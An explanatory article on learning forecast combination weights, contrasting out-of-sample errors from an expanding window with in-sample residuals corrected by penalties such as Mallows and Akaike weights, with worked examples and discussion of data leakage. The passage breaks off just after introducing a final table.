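# Learning forecast combination weights from out-of-sample forecasts made with an expanding window

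## How combination weights are learned with an expanding window

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by averaging them. A central bank, for example, may combine the inflation forecasts from three models with those from a survey of outside economists. In a 1969 article, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001) in a volume of Granger's papers, the econometrician Clive Granger and J. M. Bates advised against keeping only the forecast with the best record. A discarded forecast, they wrote, "nearly always contains some useful independent information", because it rests on different variables or on a different assumption about how the variables are related.

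George Barnard showed in 1963 that the simple average of two forecasts of world airline traffic had a smaller error variance than either forecast alone. Bates and Granger then generalised this by letting the weights differ and setting them from each forecast's past errors, as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed fifty years of the large literature that followed in *Forecast combinations*, and counted combination among the subjects of 13.8% of all forecasting papers published in 2021.

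A forecaster first has to decide whether to learn weights at all. A simple average needs no track record, and it often does as well as or better than estimated optimal weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. A forecaster who wants unequal weights then has to decide which past errors to learn them from. Both decisions also arise in reconciliation, where a forecaster adjusts separate forecasts of a total and its parts (such as national and regional sales) so that the parts add up to the total. Wang and colleagues class reconciliation as a type of forecast combination.

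### Forecasts, weights and two kinds of error

A base forecast is one of the individual forecasts that go into the combination. Its combination weight is the share it receives. With m base forecasts f₁, …, fₘ and weights w₁, …, wₘ, the combined forecast is the weighted sum

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ.

Equal weighting gives each of the m forecasts a weight of 1/m. The forecast origin is the last date whose data a forecast may use, and the forecast horizon, h, is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. A forecast of the fourth quarter that uses data through the first quarter of the same year has a horizon of three quarters.

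In forecasting, "error" can mean either an in-sample residual or an out-of-sample error. An in-sample residual is the difference between an observation and the value fitted by a model estimated on data that include that observation. An out-of-sample error is the difference between an observation and a forecast made using only earlier data.

An example from Bates and Granger, which Clements reworks, shows how much in-sample residuals can differ from out-of-sample errors. The series is an output index for gas, electricity and water, which was 58 in 1948 and 62 in 1949. One base model is a straight-line trend and the other an exponential trend. Each has two parameters, so both curves pass exactly through the two observations. All the in-sample residuals are therefore zero and give no basis for preferring either model. Extended to 1950, the line gives 66 and the exponential about 66.3. The actual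 figure was 67, so the out-of-sample errors were 1.0 and 0.7.

Survey forecasts do not raise this difficulty. An economist who submitted a forecast in March could not have used June's data, so the forecast error is out-of-sample by construction. But a forecaster can fit a model today and compute its residuals for any past date, and recovering the errors the model would have made at the time takes extra work.

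### Three ways to set the weights

Bates and Granger looked for the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. They treated pairs of forecasts, and Newbold and Granger extended the result to any number in 1974. It assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and that the error variances stay constant. Let Σ be the error covariance matrix, the table of the variances of the base forecasts' errors and of how those errors move together. If the weights sum to one, the combined error is the same weighted sum of the individual errors, and its variance is w'Σw. The minimising weights are

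w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1'Σ⁻¹1),

where 1 is a column of ones.

At the optimal weights, every base forecast's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If forecast A's error had a higher covariance with the combined error than forecast B's, moving a little weight from A to B would lower the combined variance. Equal covariances mean that Σw is a constant times the column of ones, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹1, and the denominator in the formula scales the weights to sum to one. The resulting variance is 1/(1'Σ⁻¹1). It cannot exceed the variance of the best single forecast, because putting all the weight on that forecast is one of the allowed choices of weights.

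For two forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, the weight on the first reduces to

w₁ = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

The weights can be negative or greater than one. With variances 4 and 6 and a covariance of 4.5, the formula gives 1.5 and −0.5. The negative weight makes sense because the two forecasts share so much of their error that the worse one is most useful for estimating the shared part, which the combination then subtracts. With this much shared error, a modest mistake in estimating the covariance also changes the weights a lot.

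The true Σ is unknown in practice, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that it can be estimated from past errors, prior information or both. The usual estimate is the sample version, which averages the product of each pair of forecasts' errors across dates. Ten base forecasts require estimates of 55 separate variances and covariances, and the estimated matrix has no inverse if there are more forecasts than dates.

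A second route runs through ordinary regression. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, proposed regressing past outcomes on the past forecasts of those outcomes and using the fitted coefficients as weights. They considered three versions:

- no constant, with weights that sum to one (m − 1 free coefficients);
- no constant, with unrestricted weights (m coefficients);
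- a constant, with unrestricted weights (m + 1 coefficients).

When the weights are constrained to sum to one, least squares gives exactly the optimal formula with the sample matrix in place of the true matrix Σ. The constraint makes the combined forecast's error equal to the weighted sum of the individual errors, so least squares minimises the sample version of w'Σw.

Granger and Ramanathan preferred the version with a constant, because it corrects for base forecasts that are persistently too high or too low and allows for forecasts whose swings are too large or too small. It has two more coefficients than the restricted version. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can improve predictions, and found small gains from imposing them on forecasts of US gross national product. For series with a strong trend, which need extra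 care in the unrestricted regressions, Clements suggests regressing actual changes on predicted changes, or regressing one forecast's error on the difference between the two forecasts.

The third method drops the covariances. Each weight is proportional to the inverse of that forecast's mean squared error (MSE):

wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / (1/MSE₁ + … + 1/MSEₘ).

For unbiased forecasts, this is the optimal formula with every covariance set to zero. All the weights are positive, and the forecaster has m numbers to estimate instead of m(m + 1)/2. Bates and Granger suggested it because correlations between errors are hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues report that Newbold and Granger in 1974, and Winkler and Makridakis in 1983, found across many series that combinations that ignored the correlations did better than those that used them. A common generalisation, set out in the World Bank's *Forecast Combination*,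 raises each MSE to a power κ before inverting it. Setting κ to zero gives equal weights, κ = 1 gives the formula above, and larger values give more weight to the most accurate forecasts.

All of these methods start from a table with one row per date and one column per base forecast. They can compute weights from either in-sample residuals or out-of-sample errors, so the forecaster has to choose between the two when filling in the table.

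### The expanding-window procedure

An expanding window is an estimation sample that keeps its first date and gains observations as the forecast origin moves forward. A forecaster can use it to make forecasts from past dates while withholding the later data, the kind of exercise that Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, describes as mimicking actual forecasting. The literature calls the resulting errors "pseudo out-of-sample" because the forecaster makes the forecasts after the fact.

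The forecaster chooses a first origin far enough into the series to give every base model a reasonable sample, then fits each model on the data up to that date. Each model produces a forecast, and the forecaster compares it with the actual value and stores the error. The forecaster then adds one observation to the sample and repeats these steps until the data run out. One of the weighting methods then computes the weights from the stored errors. Finally, the forecaster refits the base models on the whole series and uses the weights to combine their forecasts of future values.

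In pseudocode, for T observations, m base models, first origin R and horizon h:

```
for t = R, R+1, ..., T-h:
    for each base model i:
        fit model i on y[1..t]
        f = model i's forecast of y[t+h]
        E[t+h, i] = y[t+h] - f        # file under the date of the outcome

w = learn_weights(E)

for each base model i:
    refit model i on y[1..T]
    g[i] = model i's forecast of y[T+h]

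combined forecast of y[T+h] = w[1]*g[1] + ... + w[m]*g[m]
```

For the regressions, the table has to hold the forecasts and outcomes as well as the errors.

Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, used this design on 14 US macroeconomic variables. They first fitted their models on 30 quarters, from the third quarter of 1981 to the end of 1988, then re-estimated them each quarter as the window grew. For all but one variable, this produced 68 forecasts at each horizon from one to four quarters.

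Machine-learning researchers call this idea stacking. They train a second model to combine base forecasts, using forecasts of data the base models had not seen. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, move the forecast origin forward one block at a time. To forecast H periods ahead, they hold back the last K blocks of H observations each. They train every base model on the data before the first block, forecast that block, add its observations to the training data, and repeat for the next block. This takes K rounds of training instead of one per observation, which matters when some of the base models are neural networks.

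Another way to save computation is to keep a model's coefficients fixed and update only the data that go into it, which Tashman, in a 2000 review of out-of-sample tests, distinguishes from re-estimating the coefficients at each origin. Staněk's "fixed scheme" needs the least computation because it fits the model once, on the first stretch of data, and forecasts everything after it. The errors are still out-of-sample, but they come from a model that was not fitted to the later data, while the model that makes the live forecast will have been.

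A rolling window has a fixed length and drops its oldest observation whenever it gains a new one. It adapts faster than an expanding window when conditions change, but leaves less data for fitting each model.

### An example with 40 quarters

Suppose a forecaster has 40 quarterly observations and two base models, A and B, and sets the first origin at quarter 20. The forecaster fits both models on quarters 1 to 20 and forecasts quarter 21, then fits them on quarters 1 to 21 and forecasts quarter 22, and so on until the models are fitted on quarters 1 to 39 to forecast quarter 40. These 20 origins require 40 fits and give 20 one-step errors for each model. Two more fits, on all 40 quarters, produce the base forecasts of quarter 41.

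Suppose A's errors have a variance of 4, B's have a variance of 6, and their covariance is 2. The optimal weight on A is (6 − 2)/(4 + 6 − 4) = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for B. The combined variance is

(2/3)² × 4 + (1/3)² × 6 + 2 × (2/3) × (1/3) × 2 = 3.33.

If the errors average zero, inverse-MSE weights come out at 0.6 and 0.4, close to the optimum although they leave out the covariance.

| Weights | A | B | Error variance |
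|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Inverse MSE | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
| Optimal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

Most of the benefit comes from combining the forecasts at all. Switching from A alone to the simple average cuts the variance by 0.50, and switching from the simple average to the optimal weights cuts it by another 0.17.

The forecaster would need the true variances and covariance to gain even that 0.17, but has only estimates from 20 pairs of errors. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that, under conditions that favour least squares, estimating the weights is expected to raise the mean squared error by the optimal variance times (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of errors. Here that is 3.33 × 1/20, or 0.17. On average, then, weights learned from these 20 pairs would do no better than the simple average,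 and a gain would require a longer record.

### Details that cause mistakes

The most common mistake at horizons longer than one period is to use forecasts whose outcomes are not yet known. At date t, the latest h-step forecast with a known outcome is the one made at t − h. The formulas must exclude later forecasts, and the World Bank's version of the regression does so by ending the sum over past forecasts at origin t − h. In the example, a forecaster at quarter 40 can use only the 17 four-quarter-ahead errors from origins 20 to 36, compared with 20 one-quarter-ahead errors. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) shows the same reduction on a series of 25 observations with origins starting at 17, which yields eight one-step errors, seven two-step errors and six three-step errors.

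This mistake can happen in a historical test, where the later outcomes are already in the data, but not in a live forecast, where they do not exist yet. Suppose the forecaster tests how the method would have worked at quarter 30. Only seven four-quarter errors were available then, from origins 20 to 26, but software can make it easy to include later ones. Hyndman's *tsCV*, an R function, returns a matrix of errors with one column per horizon and labels each row with the origin, the last date of the training data. The row for quarter 30 in the fourth column therefore contains an error that depends on quarter 34. Selecting all rows up to 30 lets the weights depend on outcomes from the next four quarters. The pseudocode above avoids this by filing each error under the date of its outcome.

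Long-horizon errors also overlap, so 17 of them carry much less information than 17 independent errors would. For example, the four-quarter errors from origins 20 and 21 cover quarters 21 to 24 and 22 to 25, so both include the surprises from quarters 22 to 24.

The best weights may also differ by horizon. A model that tracks recent movements closely can forecast very well one quarter ahead but poorly a year ahead, while a model that returns quickly to the long-run average may do the opposite. Aiolfi and colleagues compute inverse-MSE weights from errors at the same horizon as the forecast they are combining. Bosch and colleagues' linear combinations allow weights to vary by series and by horizon, or to be tied together across either. Separate weights for four horizons require estimating four times as many weights from the same history, so tying them together is often reasonable when the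 history is short.

The errors also have to be comparable. If one forecaster's record covers a calm decade and another's includes a recession, the difference between their mean squared errors partly reflects the periods rather than the forecasters' skill. Aiolfi and colleagues deal with this in survey data, where participants come and go, by calculating each forecaster's record on a common overlapping sample and requiring at least ten consecutive shared observations. They also estimate their models on the data as published at the time, because statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP for years afterwards, and a model fitted on the revised numbers uses information that was not available at the forecast origin. Every modelling choice must likewise use only the data available at the origin. A forecaster who picks the number of lags using all 40 quarters and then simulates forecasts from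 quarter 20 onwards has used later data in the early forecasts, even if every coefficient is estimated on the proper window.

The forecaster uses two windows, which are easily confused. One is the sample used to fit the base models, and the other is the set of stored forecast errors used to compute the weights. Each can expand or roll independently of the other. A forecaster might fit the models on all the data since quarter 1 but learn the weights from only the last 12 errors, if they think the models' parameters are stable but their relative accuracy changes. In the formulas that Wang and colleagues collect from Bates and Granger, ν is the number of recent errors used to compute the weights. Other versions use all the errors but give older ones less weight.

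The choice of first origin affects both windows. An early origin yields many errors, but the first of them come from models fitted on very little data, as with the trend lines that had two observations each. A later origin avoids these poorly estimated models but leaves fewer errors. Staněk describes this trade-off as inevitable, and it affects long series as well as short ones. Past errors are also slightly biased against complicated models, because they come from fits on less data than the live forecast uses. In the 40-quarter example, the past fits use 20 to 39 observations and the live forecast uses 40. A model with many parameters gains more from the extra data than a simple one, so its past errors somewhat understate how well it will do next.

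The forecaster should evaluate the weights on different errors from those used to learn them. Restricted least-squares weights minimise the squared error on the table they are learned from, so they always match or beat equal weights on that table, even if they do worse on new data. A fair comparison needs a test period, a final stretch of data used neither to fit the base models nor to learn the weights. With 40 quarters, one could set aside quarters 33 to 40, learn weights from the 12 one-step errors for quarters 21 to 32, and compare methods on the last eight. After forecasting each test quarter, but not before, the forecaster may use its data to update the models and weights, as would happen in real use. Bosch and colleagues apply the same principle when they stack combinations on top of combinations. They train the lower combiners on all the validation blocks except the last, train the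 upper one on the last block, and then retrain the lower combiners on every block.

The gas, electricity and water series shows how much hindsight can affect the weights. Over 1950 to 1965, the sum of squared errors was 84.4 for the exponential trend and 263.3 for the linear trend. A combination with weights of 0.16 on the linear trend and 0.84 on the exponential reduced the sum to 78.8. The errors were out-of-sample, since each forecast used data only up to the year before, but as Clements notes, the weights come from the full set of errors, and no one could have used them during those years. The same least-squares formula puts about 0.93 on the linear trend when applied only to the errors for 1950 to 1957.

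## The case for learning weights from out-of-sample errors

A forecaster learns weights to rely more on the base forecasts that will be more accurate on future data. Past out-of-sample errors measure that kind of accuracy directly, whereas in-sample residuals come from outcomes used to estimate the model's coefficients. Adding coefficients makes almost any model fit more closely, even when its forecasts don't improve, so weights learned from residuals tend to favour the most flexible model in the pool. For least squares regression, the size of this effect has an exact formula.

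### How far least squares residuals understate the error

Suppose the outcomes follow y = Xβ + ε, where X holds k predictors for n observations and the noise terms in ε are independent with variance σ². Least squares turns the outcomes into fitted values Hy, where H = X(X'X)⁻¹X' is a projection with trace k that leaves Xβ unchanged. The fitted values are therefore Xβ + Hε, so the estimated coefficients partly fit the noise.

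The residuals are ε − Hε, and their expected sum of squares is σ²(n − k). Now imagine a second set of outcomes with the same predictors and fresh noise ε*. The errors of the fitted model on these are ε* − Hε. The two parts are independent, so their expected sums of squares add up to σ²n + σ²k. Dividing by n gives

expected in-sample error = σ²(1 − k/n)

expected error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + k/n).

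Fitting the coefficients to noise lowers the in-sample error and raises the error on new data by the same amount. Statisticians call the gap, 2σ²k/n, the optimism of the fit. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives Bradley Efron's general version, which holds for any fitting method: optimism is 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its own fitted value. The more strongly outcomes influence their own fitted values, the more the in-sample error understates the error on new data.

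Suppose we fit two regressions to 50 observations. Model A has 2 coefficients and an error variance of 1.1, if we treat the terms it omits as extra noise. Model B has 20 coefficients and an error variance of 1.0.

| Errors used | A | B | Inverse-MSE weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample residuals | 1.056 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| New outcomes | 1.144 | 1.40 | 0.45 |

Model B would forecast better than the other model if both had their true coefficients, but it forecasts worse when the coefficients are estimated from 50 observations. Weights based on residuals still give it nearly two thirds of the combination.

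The size of the distortion depends on the pool and the sample. If all the base models had the same number of coefficients, the factor 1 − k/n would cancel out of the inverse-MSE weights. With 2,000 observations, B's two weights would be 0.526 and 0.522. The argument is therefore strongest when the series is short and the pool mixes simple and complicated models.

The gap is also wider in forecasting than the formula implies, because a forecast uses new values of the predictors. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) confirms 2σ²k/n for fixed predictors and shows that the result changes for random ones. If the predictors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the regression has no constant, the expected error on new data is σ²(1 + k/(n − k − 1)). B's error is then 1.69 and A's is 1.15, which reduces B's weight to 0.40.

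### When one regression contains another

Inverse-MSE weights ignore the covariance between the two models' errors. Weights that use it can fail completely, as when one regression nests another, meaning it includes all of the smaller model's predictors plus others. For example, a regression on the last four quarters nests a regression on the last quarter alone, provided both are fitted to the same dates.

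Let ŷ_L and ŷ_S be the fitted values of the larger and smaller models, and give the larger one a weight of w. The residual of the combination is

y − wŷ_L − (1 − w)ŷ_S = (y − ŷ_L) + (1 − w)(ŷ_L − ŷ_S).

Least squares makes y − ŷ_L orthogonal to every linear combination of the larger model's predictors. The difference ŷ_L − ŷ_S is one of those combinations, because the larger model contains all the smaller model's predictors. The cross term therefore vanishes, and the sum of squared residuals is

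RSS(w) = RSS_L + (1 − w)²‖ŷ_L − ŷ_S‖².

This is smallest at w = 1, so the larger model receives all the weight. The result is the same if the weights need not sum to one, because any combination of the two fitted series is a possible fit of the larger regression, and that regression's fitted series is already the closest such fit to y.

The proof doesn't require the extra predictors to be useful, so least squares would give no weight to the smaller model even if they were random numbers. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023) note in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* that in a nested sequence of any length, all the weight likewise goes to the most complex model.

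### Models that fit their training data almost perfectly

Some machine-learning methods can fit every training observation exactly, as the two trend lines did in the gas, electricity and water example. Their in-sample error is then zero, so the inverse-MSE formula divides by zero. A near-perfect fit is also a problem, because a flexible learner with an in-sample error of 0.01 receives a weight of 0.99 against model A, whatever its error on new data.

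Patil and colleagues explain why rescaling the training residuals cannot solve this problem. Every model that fits the training data perfectly has the same optimism, 2σ². Some of these models behave smoothly between the training points and predict new data well, while others swing wildly. Their residuals are identical, so separating the good models from the bad requires data that they did not train on.

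### Long horizons and survey forecasts

The residuals that regression software reports are usually one-step errors, but the best weights can differ by horizon. Wang and colleagues' formula for the optimal weights h periods ahead therefore uses the covariance matrix of the h-step errors.

Suppose a monthly series follows yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where the shocks have a variance of 1. One base forecast repeats the latest value, and the other is always the long-run mean of zero. One month ahead, the error variances are 1.05 for the latest value and 5.26 for the mean, so inverse-MSE weights put 0.83 on the latest value. Twelve months ahead, the variances are 7.55 and 5.26, so the weight on the latest value should be 0.41. Neither forecast has estimated coefficients, so the difference in weights comes entirely from the horizon.

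A forecaster can calculate twelve-month errors within the sample by running a fitted model forward from each past date. These errors have the right horizon but still tend to be smaller than out-of-sample errors, because the model's coefficients were estimated from the outcomes it is predicting.

Survey forecasts have no in-sample residuals because they don't come from a fitted model. Combining a survey with models A and B therefore requires out-of-sample errors for the survey, and comparing these with the models' in-sample residuals would bias the weights against the survey. If the survey's mean squared error is 1.2, B would get twice the survey's weight based on its in-sample mean squared error of 0.60, but slightly less weight than the survey based on its out-of-sample error of 1.40.

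### From stacking to the expanding window

One way to correct for optimism is to add a penalty for the missing 2σ²k/n. Another is to replace the residuals with errors on data the models have not seen, which is the idea behind stacking. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, observed that reproducing the training data is trivial, since a look-up table can do it, and that the interesting questions are almost always about cases outside those data.

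Wolpert's method removes one observation, trains every base model on the rest, and uses each to predict the missing outcome. These predictions and the true outcome form one row of a new training set. After repeating this for every observation, the method trains a second model on the new set to predict the outcome from the base models' predictions. It then retrains the base models on all the data and uses the second model to combine their new predictions. Choosing the single model with the lowest cross-validation error is a special case in which the second model must put all its weight on one input.

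Leo Breiman turned this into a practical way to learn linear weights in 1996. Chen and colleagues recount that in one test, Breiman combined a large decision tree with a sequence of smaller trees made by pruning it. These models are nested, so in-sample least squares would have kept only the largest tree. Breiman used cross-validated predictions instead, and consistently found that the combination had a lower mean squared error than the single model with the lowest cross-validation error.

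Out-of-sample errors remove the bias towards flexible models, but weights estimated from them can still be noisy. Breiman's base predictions were highly correlated, and unrestricted least squares often overfitted even when it was fitted to cross-validated predictions. He first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on requiring every weight to be non-negative. The resulting weights summed to about one, although he did not constrain their sum.

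### Why shuffling does not work for most time series

Ordinary cross-validation assigns observations to training and test sets at random. With a daily series, a model may be trained on Monday and Wednesday and tested on Tuesday. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes this as turning a forecasting problem into one of filling in missing values. A model that interpolates well between neighbouring days can therefore receive a large weight, even though a live forecast can use data only from earlier days.

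Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, tested shuffling on pure noise, where no forecasting skill is possible. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation between forecasts and outcomes (the information coefficient) of 0.32. Five contiguous blocks gave 0.004, although they used just as much future data for training. Li shows that the harm depends on how close the later training data are to the test point, and that it fades with distance when the series has a short memory. Targets that span several periods create the same problem even if the periods are independent, because neighbouring targets overlap.

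The effect on real forecasts can be much smaller. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) compares four ways of validating one tree-based model. Shuffled cross-validation gave a normalised error of 11.02%, while three methods that preserved time order gave between 11.61% and 11.69%. The difference appeared mainly when the inputs included lagged and daily values, which neighbouring hours share. With weather inputs alone, the four errors were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

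*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports an exception found by Bergmeir and colleagues in 2018: randomly chosen folds estimate the error accurately for purely autoregressive models, which use only a series' own past values, as long as the fitted models' errors are uncorrelated. A forecaster who combines only well-specified autoregressions could therefore use random folds to get more out-of-sample errors from the same data. But a pool usually includes at least one model that does not meet these conditions, and an expanding window does not require them.

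When a single model is trained on many series, the forecaster can hold out whole series as well as later dates. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared splitting only by time with splitting across series as well. They used 11 datasets and ten neural network architectures, in a test where some series were new. Splitting only by time gave slightly better estimates of the error, but splitting across series as well selected models that forecast better. The method that estimates error most accurately is therefore not always the best one for choosing between models, at least when new series keep arriving.

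### The cost of early forecast origins

The early fits in an expanding window use less data than the live forecast will, which biases past errors against complicated models. Li proves that this shortfall is unavoidable if every fit uses only earlier data. Let α be the smallest share of the sample used in any fit, and β the share of the sample that the procedure forecasts. Then α + β cannot exceed 1, a limit that an expanding window reaches. With 50 observations and a first forecast origin at observation 25, both shares are one half, and the fits use 37 observations on average, compared with 50 for the live forecast.

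The table below compares the expected one-step errors of models A and B, averaged over all origins up to observation 49, with the errors expected after the final refit. The predictors are again independent and normal.

| Errors used | A | B | Inverse-MSE weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First origin at 25 | 1.17 | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| First origin at 35 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| After the refit on all 50 | 1.15 | 1.69 | 0.40 |

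Starting at 25 makes B's weight too low by 0.10, and starting at 35 makes it too low by 0.04. Using in-sample residuals makes it too high by 0.23. In this example, the bias from starting early is less than half the size of the bias it replaces, and the forecaster can reduce it by starting later.

The later start leaves 15 errors instead of 25. If the errors were normal and independent, sampling noise would give B's weight a standard deviation of roughly 0.12 with 15 errors and 0.09 with 25. In-sample residuals would supply 50 values, which is the best practical argument for using them.

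Li's results suggest a compromise for short series. The forecaster tests on contiguous blocks and trains on everything else, including later data, except for a gap around each block, so every fit uses most of the sample. This works if the series' dependence on its past fades quickly and its behaviour stays stable. If the behaviour changes over time, widening the gap won't solve the problem, because the training data will include conditions that a forecaster at the time could not have known about.

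### Forecasts that are out-of-sample in name only

The case for out-of-sample errors also assumes that the forecasts excluded later information. Revised data break this assumption, as the GDP example showed, and so do small choices in the code. For example, neural networks often take stretches of consecutive observations as inputs. If a programmer cuts the series into these stretches before separating the training data from the test data, some of the same values end up in both. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) finds that this mistake distorted the measured error of one common type of network by more than 20% in some set-ups. Of three validation methods, 10-fold cross-validation was the most affected.

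Tuning settings on the whole series, such as the number of lags in the earlier 40-quarter example, also leaks information, and the models with the most settings to tune benefit most. Cerqueira and colleagues use nested validation to prevent this. An inner split chooses the settings within each training set, and the outer split measures the error on data not used to choose them. For an expanding window, this means tuning again at each origin, or at least fixing the settings before the first origin.

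In *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series*, Burba and Chen (2021) trained a neural network to reconcile forecasts. They tuned its settings using base models that had not seen the validation period, because using the same outcomes to fit the base models and evaluate the settings would make the evaluation too optimistic. But they trained the network itself on in-sample forecasts, from the period to which the base models had been fitted. In a separate test period, it still had significantly lower errors than five standard methods on two of four datasets and roughly matched the best of them on the other two. Learning from in-sample forecasts therefore does not always ruin a combination, although these results do not show how the network would have done with out-of-sample forecasts.

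### Pretrained forecasting models

An expanding window does not make forecasts out-of-sample if a base model was already trained on data from after the forecast origin. This can happen with a time series foundation model, a large neural network that developers train once on series from many fields and users apply to new series without further training. Moving the forecast origin back to 2015 limits the data that the user supplies, but the network's parameters may still reflect what happened in 2016.

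In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data used for 22 time series foundation models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never appeared in the training data of any of the models. An Australian electricity dataset, for example, was used to train two models and as supposedly unseen test data for two others. Renamed and rescaled copies make such overlaps hard to find.

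A model can also have lower error on a series it has never seen if it trained on related series from the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on public transport in Madrid, in which a model forecast metro ridership without training on metro data. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its training data on buses, roads and trains ended before the test period, and 248 when the data continued through it.

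Meyer and colleagues then tried a case where relevant series made up a smaller share of the training data. They trained a small network on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Extending the training data for those seven through 2020 cut the average error during the crash from about 217 to about 190. From May on, the two versions were equally accurate.

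Such errors can distort weights considerably. Suppose that a pretrained model and a conventional one are equally accurate in live use, but leakage reduces the pretrained model's past errors by the same proportion as in these experiments. Instead of 0.50, the pretrained model's inverse-MSE weight would be 0.57 with the stock-market figures and 0.76 with the Madrid figures.

A more recent study of a released model found no such advantage. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared two groups of US rain gauges over the same years, one in the training files of Chronos, a widely used foundation model, and one not. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, the study estimated that any advantage from training on a gauge was less than about 5%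 to 6% of the model's loss. Both groups recorded many of the same storms, so the comparison leaves out most of the indirect benefit that the Madrid experiment measured.

Yang and colleagues also added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models and continued the training. After 8 to 80 exposures, five of the models fitted the copied records measurably better than unseen ones. The sixth, a version of Moirai, showed no effect after 320. Both versions of TimesFM also responded to near-copies and to blends with other series. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rain-gauge records only about once, which is consistent with the absence of a visible advantage. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, and few users know how often a particular series appeared in a model's training data.

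The safest remedy is to learn weights only from outcomes dated after the model's training data end. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same restriction for benchmarks, because many developers do not publish their training data. When there are several pretrained models, Meyer and colleagues' rule is to start after the latest training cutoff among them.

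The conventional models in the pool then need errors from the same dates to be comparable. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after mid-2024 was easier to forecast than rainfall at the same stations a decade earlier. The gap was about twice the difference between their two groups of gauges. But using common dates shortens the record for every model. If the latest training data ended two years ago, a forecaster with quarterly data has at most eight one-step errors for learning the weights.

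## The case for fitting weights on the whole sample

With 50 observations, an expanding window that starts at observation 25 produces 25 forecast errors, and the earliest come from models fitted to half the data. Many econometricians consider this wasteful. A least squares regression's in-sample residuals understate its error on new data, but a forecaster can calculate the difference from theory. The forecaster can therefore fit every model to all 50 observations and add the difference back.

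### Correcting the residuals with a penalty

In 1973 the statistician Colin Mallows proposed adding 2σ²k to a regression's sum of squared residuals, where k is its number of coefficients and σ² is the noise variance. Dividing this penalty by n gives the optimism of the fit, 2σ²k/n. The usual estimate of σ² is the largest model's sum of squared residuals divided by n − k, where k is that model's number of coefficients.

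In the earlier example, model A has 2 coefficients and model B has 20. B's squared residuals add up to 30 on average, so the estimate of σ² is 30/(50 − 20) = 1.0. The penalties per observation are then 0.08 for A and 0.80 for B.

| Errors used | A | B | Inverse-MSE weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample residuals | 1.056 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Residuals plus penalty | 1.136 | 1.40 | 0.45 |
| New outcomes | 1.144 | 1.40 | 0.45 |

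The penalised errors almost equal the errors on new data, and the forecaster has held out no observations. A's penalised error is slightly low because the penalty uses B's noise variance for both models.

### Akaike weights

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies a similar penalty on a logarithmic scale. For a regression with normal errors,

AIC = n ln(in-sample MSE) + 2k,

and lower values are better. Akaike weights make each model's weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2). Bruce Hansen (2008), in *Least-squares forecast averaging*, traces the idea to a suggestion that Hirotugu Akaike made in 1979.

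With the residuals in the table, the AIC is 6.7 for A and 14.5 for B, so B's weight is only 0.02. Akaike weights are this lopsided because they depend on the total fit over all observations. A gap of ten points gives odds of about 150 to 1, however small the difference in average error. In a long series, using these weights often amounts to choosing one model.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, which approximates Bayesian averaging when the forecaster starts with vague beliefs about the coefficients. With 50 observations, the penalty for each coefficient rises from 2 points to 3.9, and B's weight falls below one in a billion.

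### Mallows weights

Akaike weights score each model separately, although a forecaster cares about the error of the combination. Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, therefore applied the Mallows penalty to the combination itself. The method chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared residuals of the combination + 2σ²(w₁k₁ + … + wₘkₘ),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The expression in brackets is the combination's effective number of coefficients.

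Suppose that A's two predictors are among B's 20. Without a penalty, least squares gives B all the weight, as it always does with nested regressions. The squared residuals add up to 52.8 for A and 30 for B on average, so with a weight of w on B the criterion is

30 + 22.8(1 − w)² + 2[20w + 2(1 − w)].

Moving weight towards A worsens the fit slowly at first but reduces the penalty at a constant rate. The two effects balance when 1 − w = 18/22.8, so B's weight is 0.21. Hansen's formula for the best weights on two nested models gives the same answer.

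The next table shows the combination's expected error on new outcomes if the predictors keep their values. A's own error is 1.136 here because the terms it omits also keep their values.

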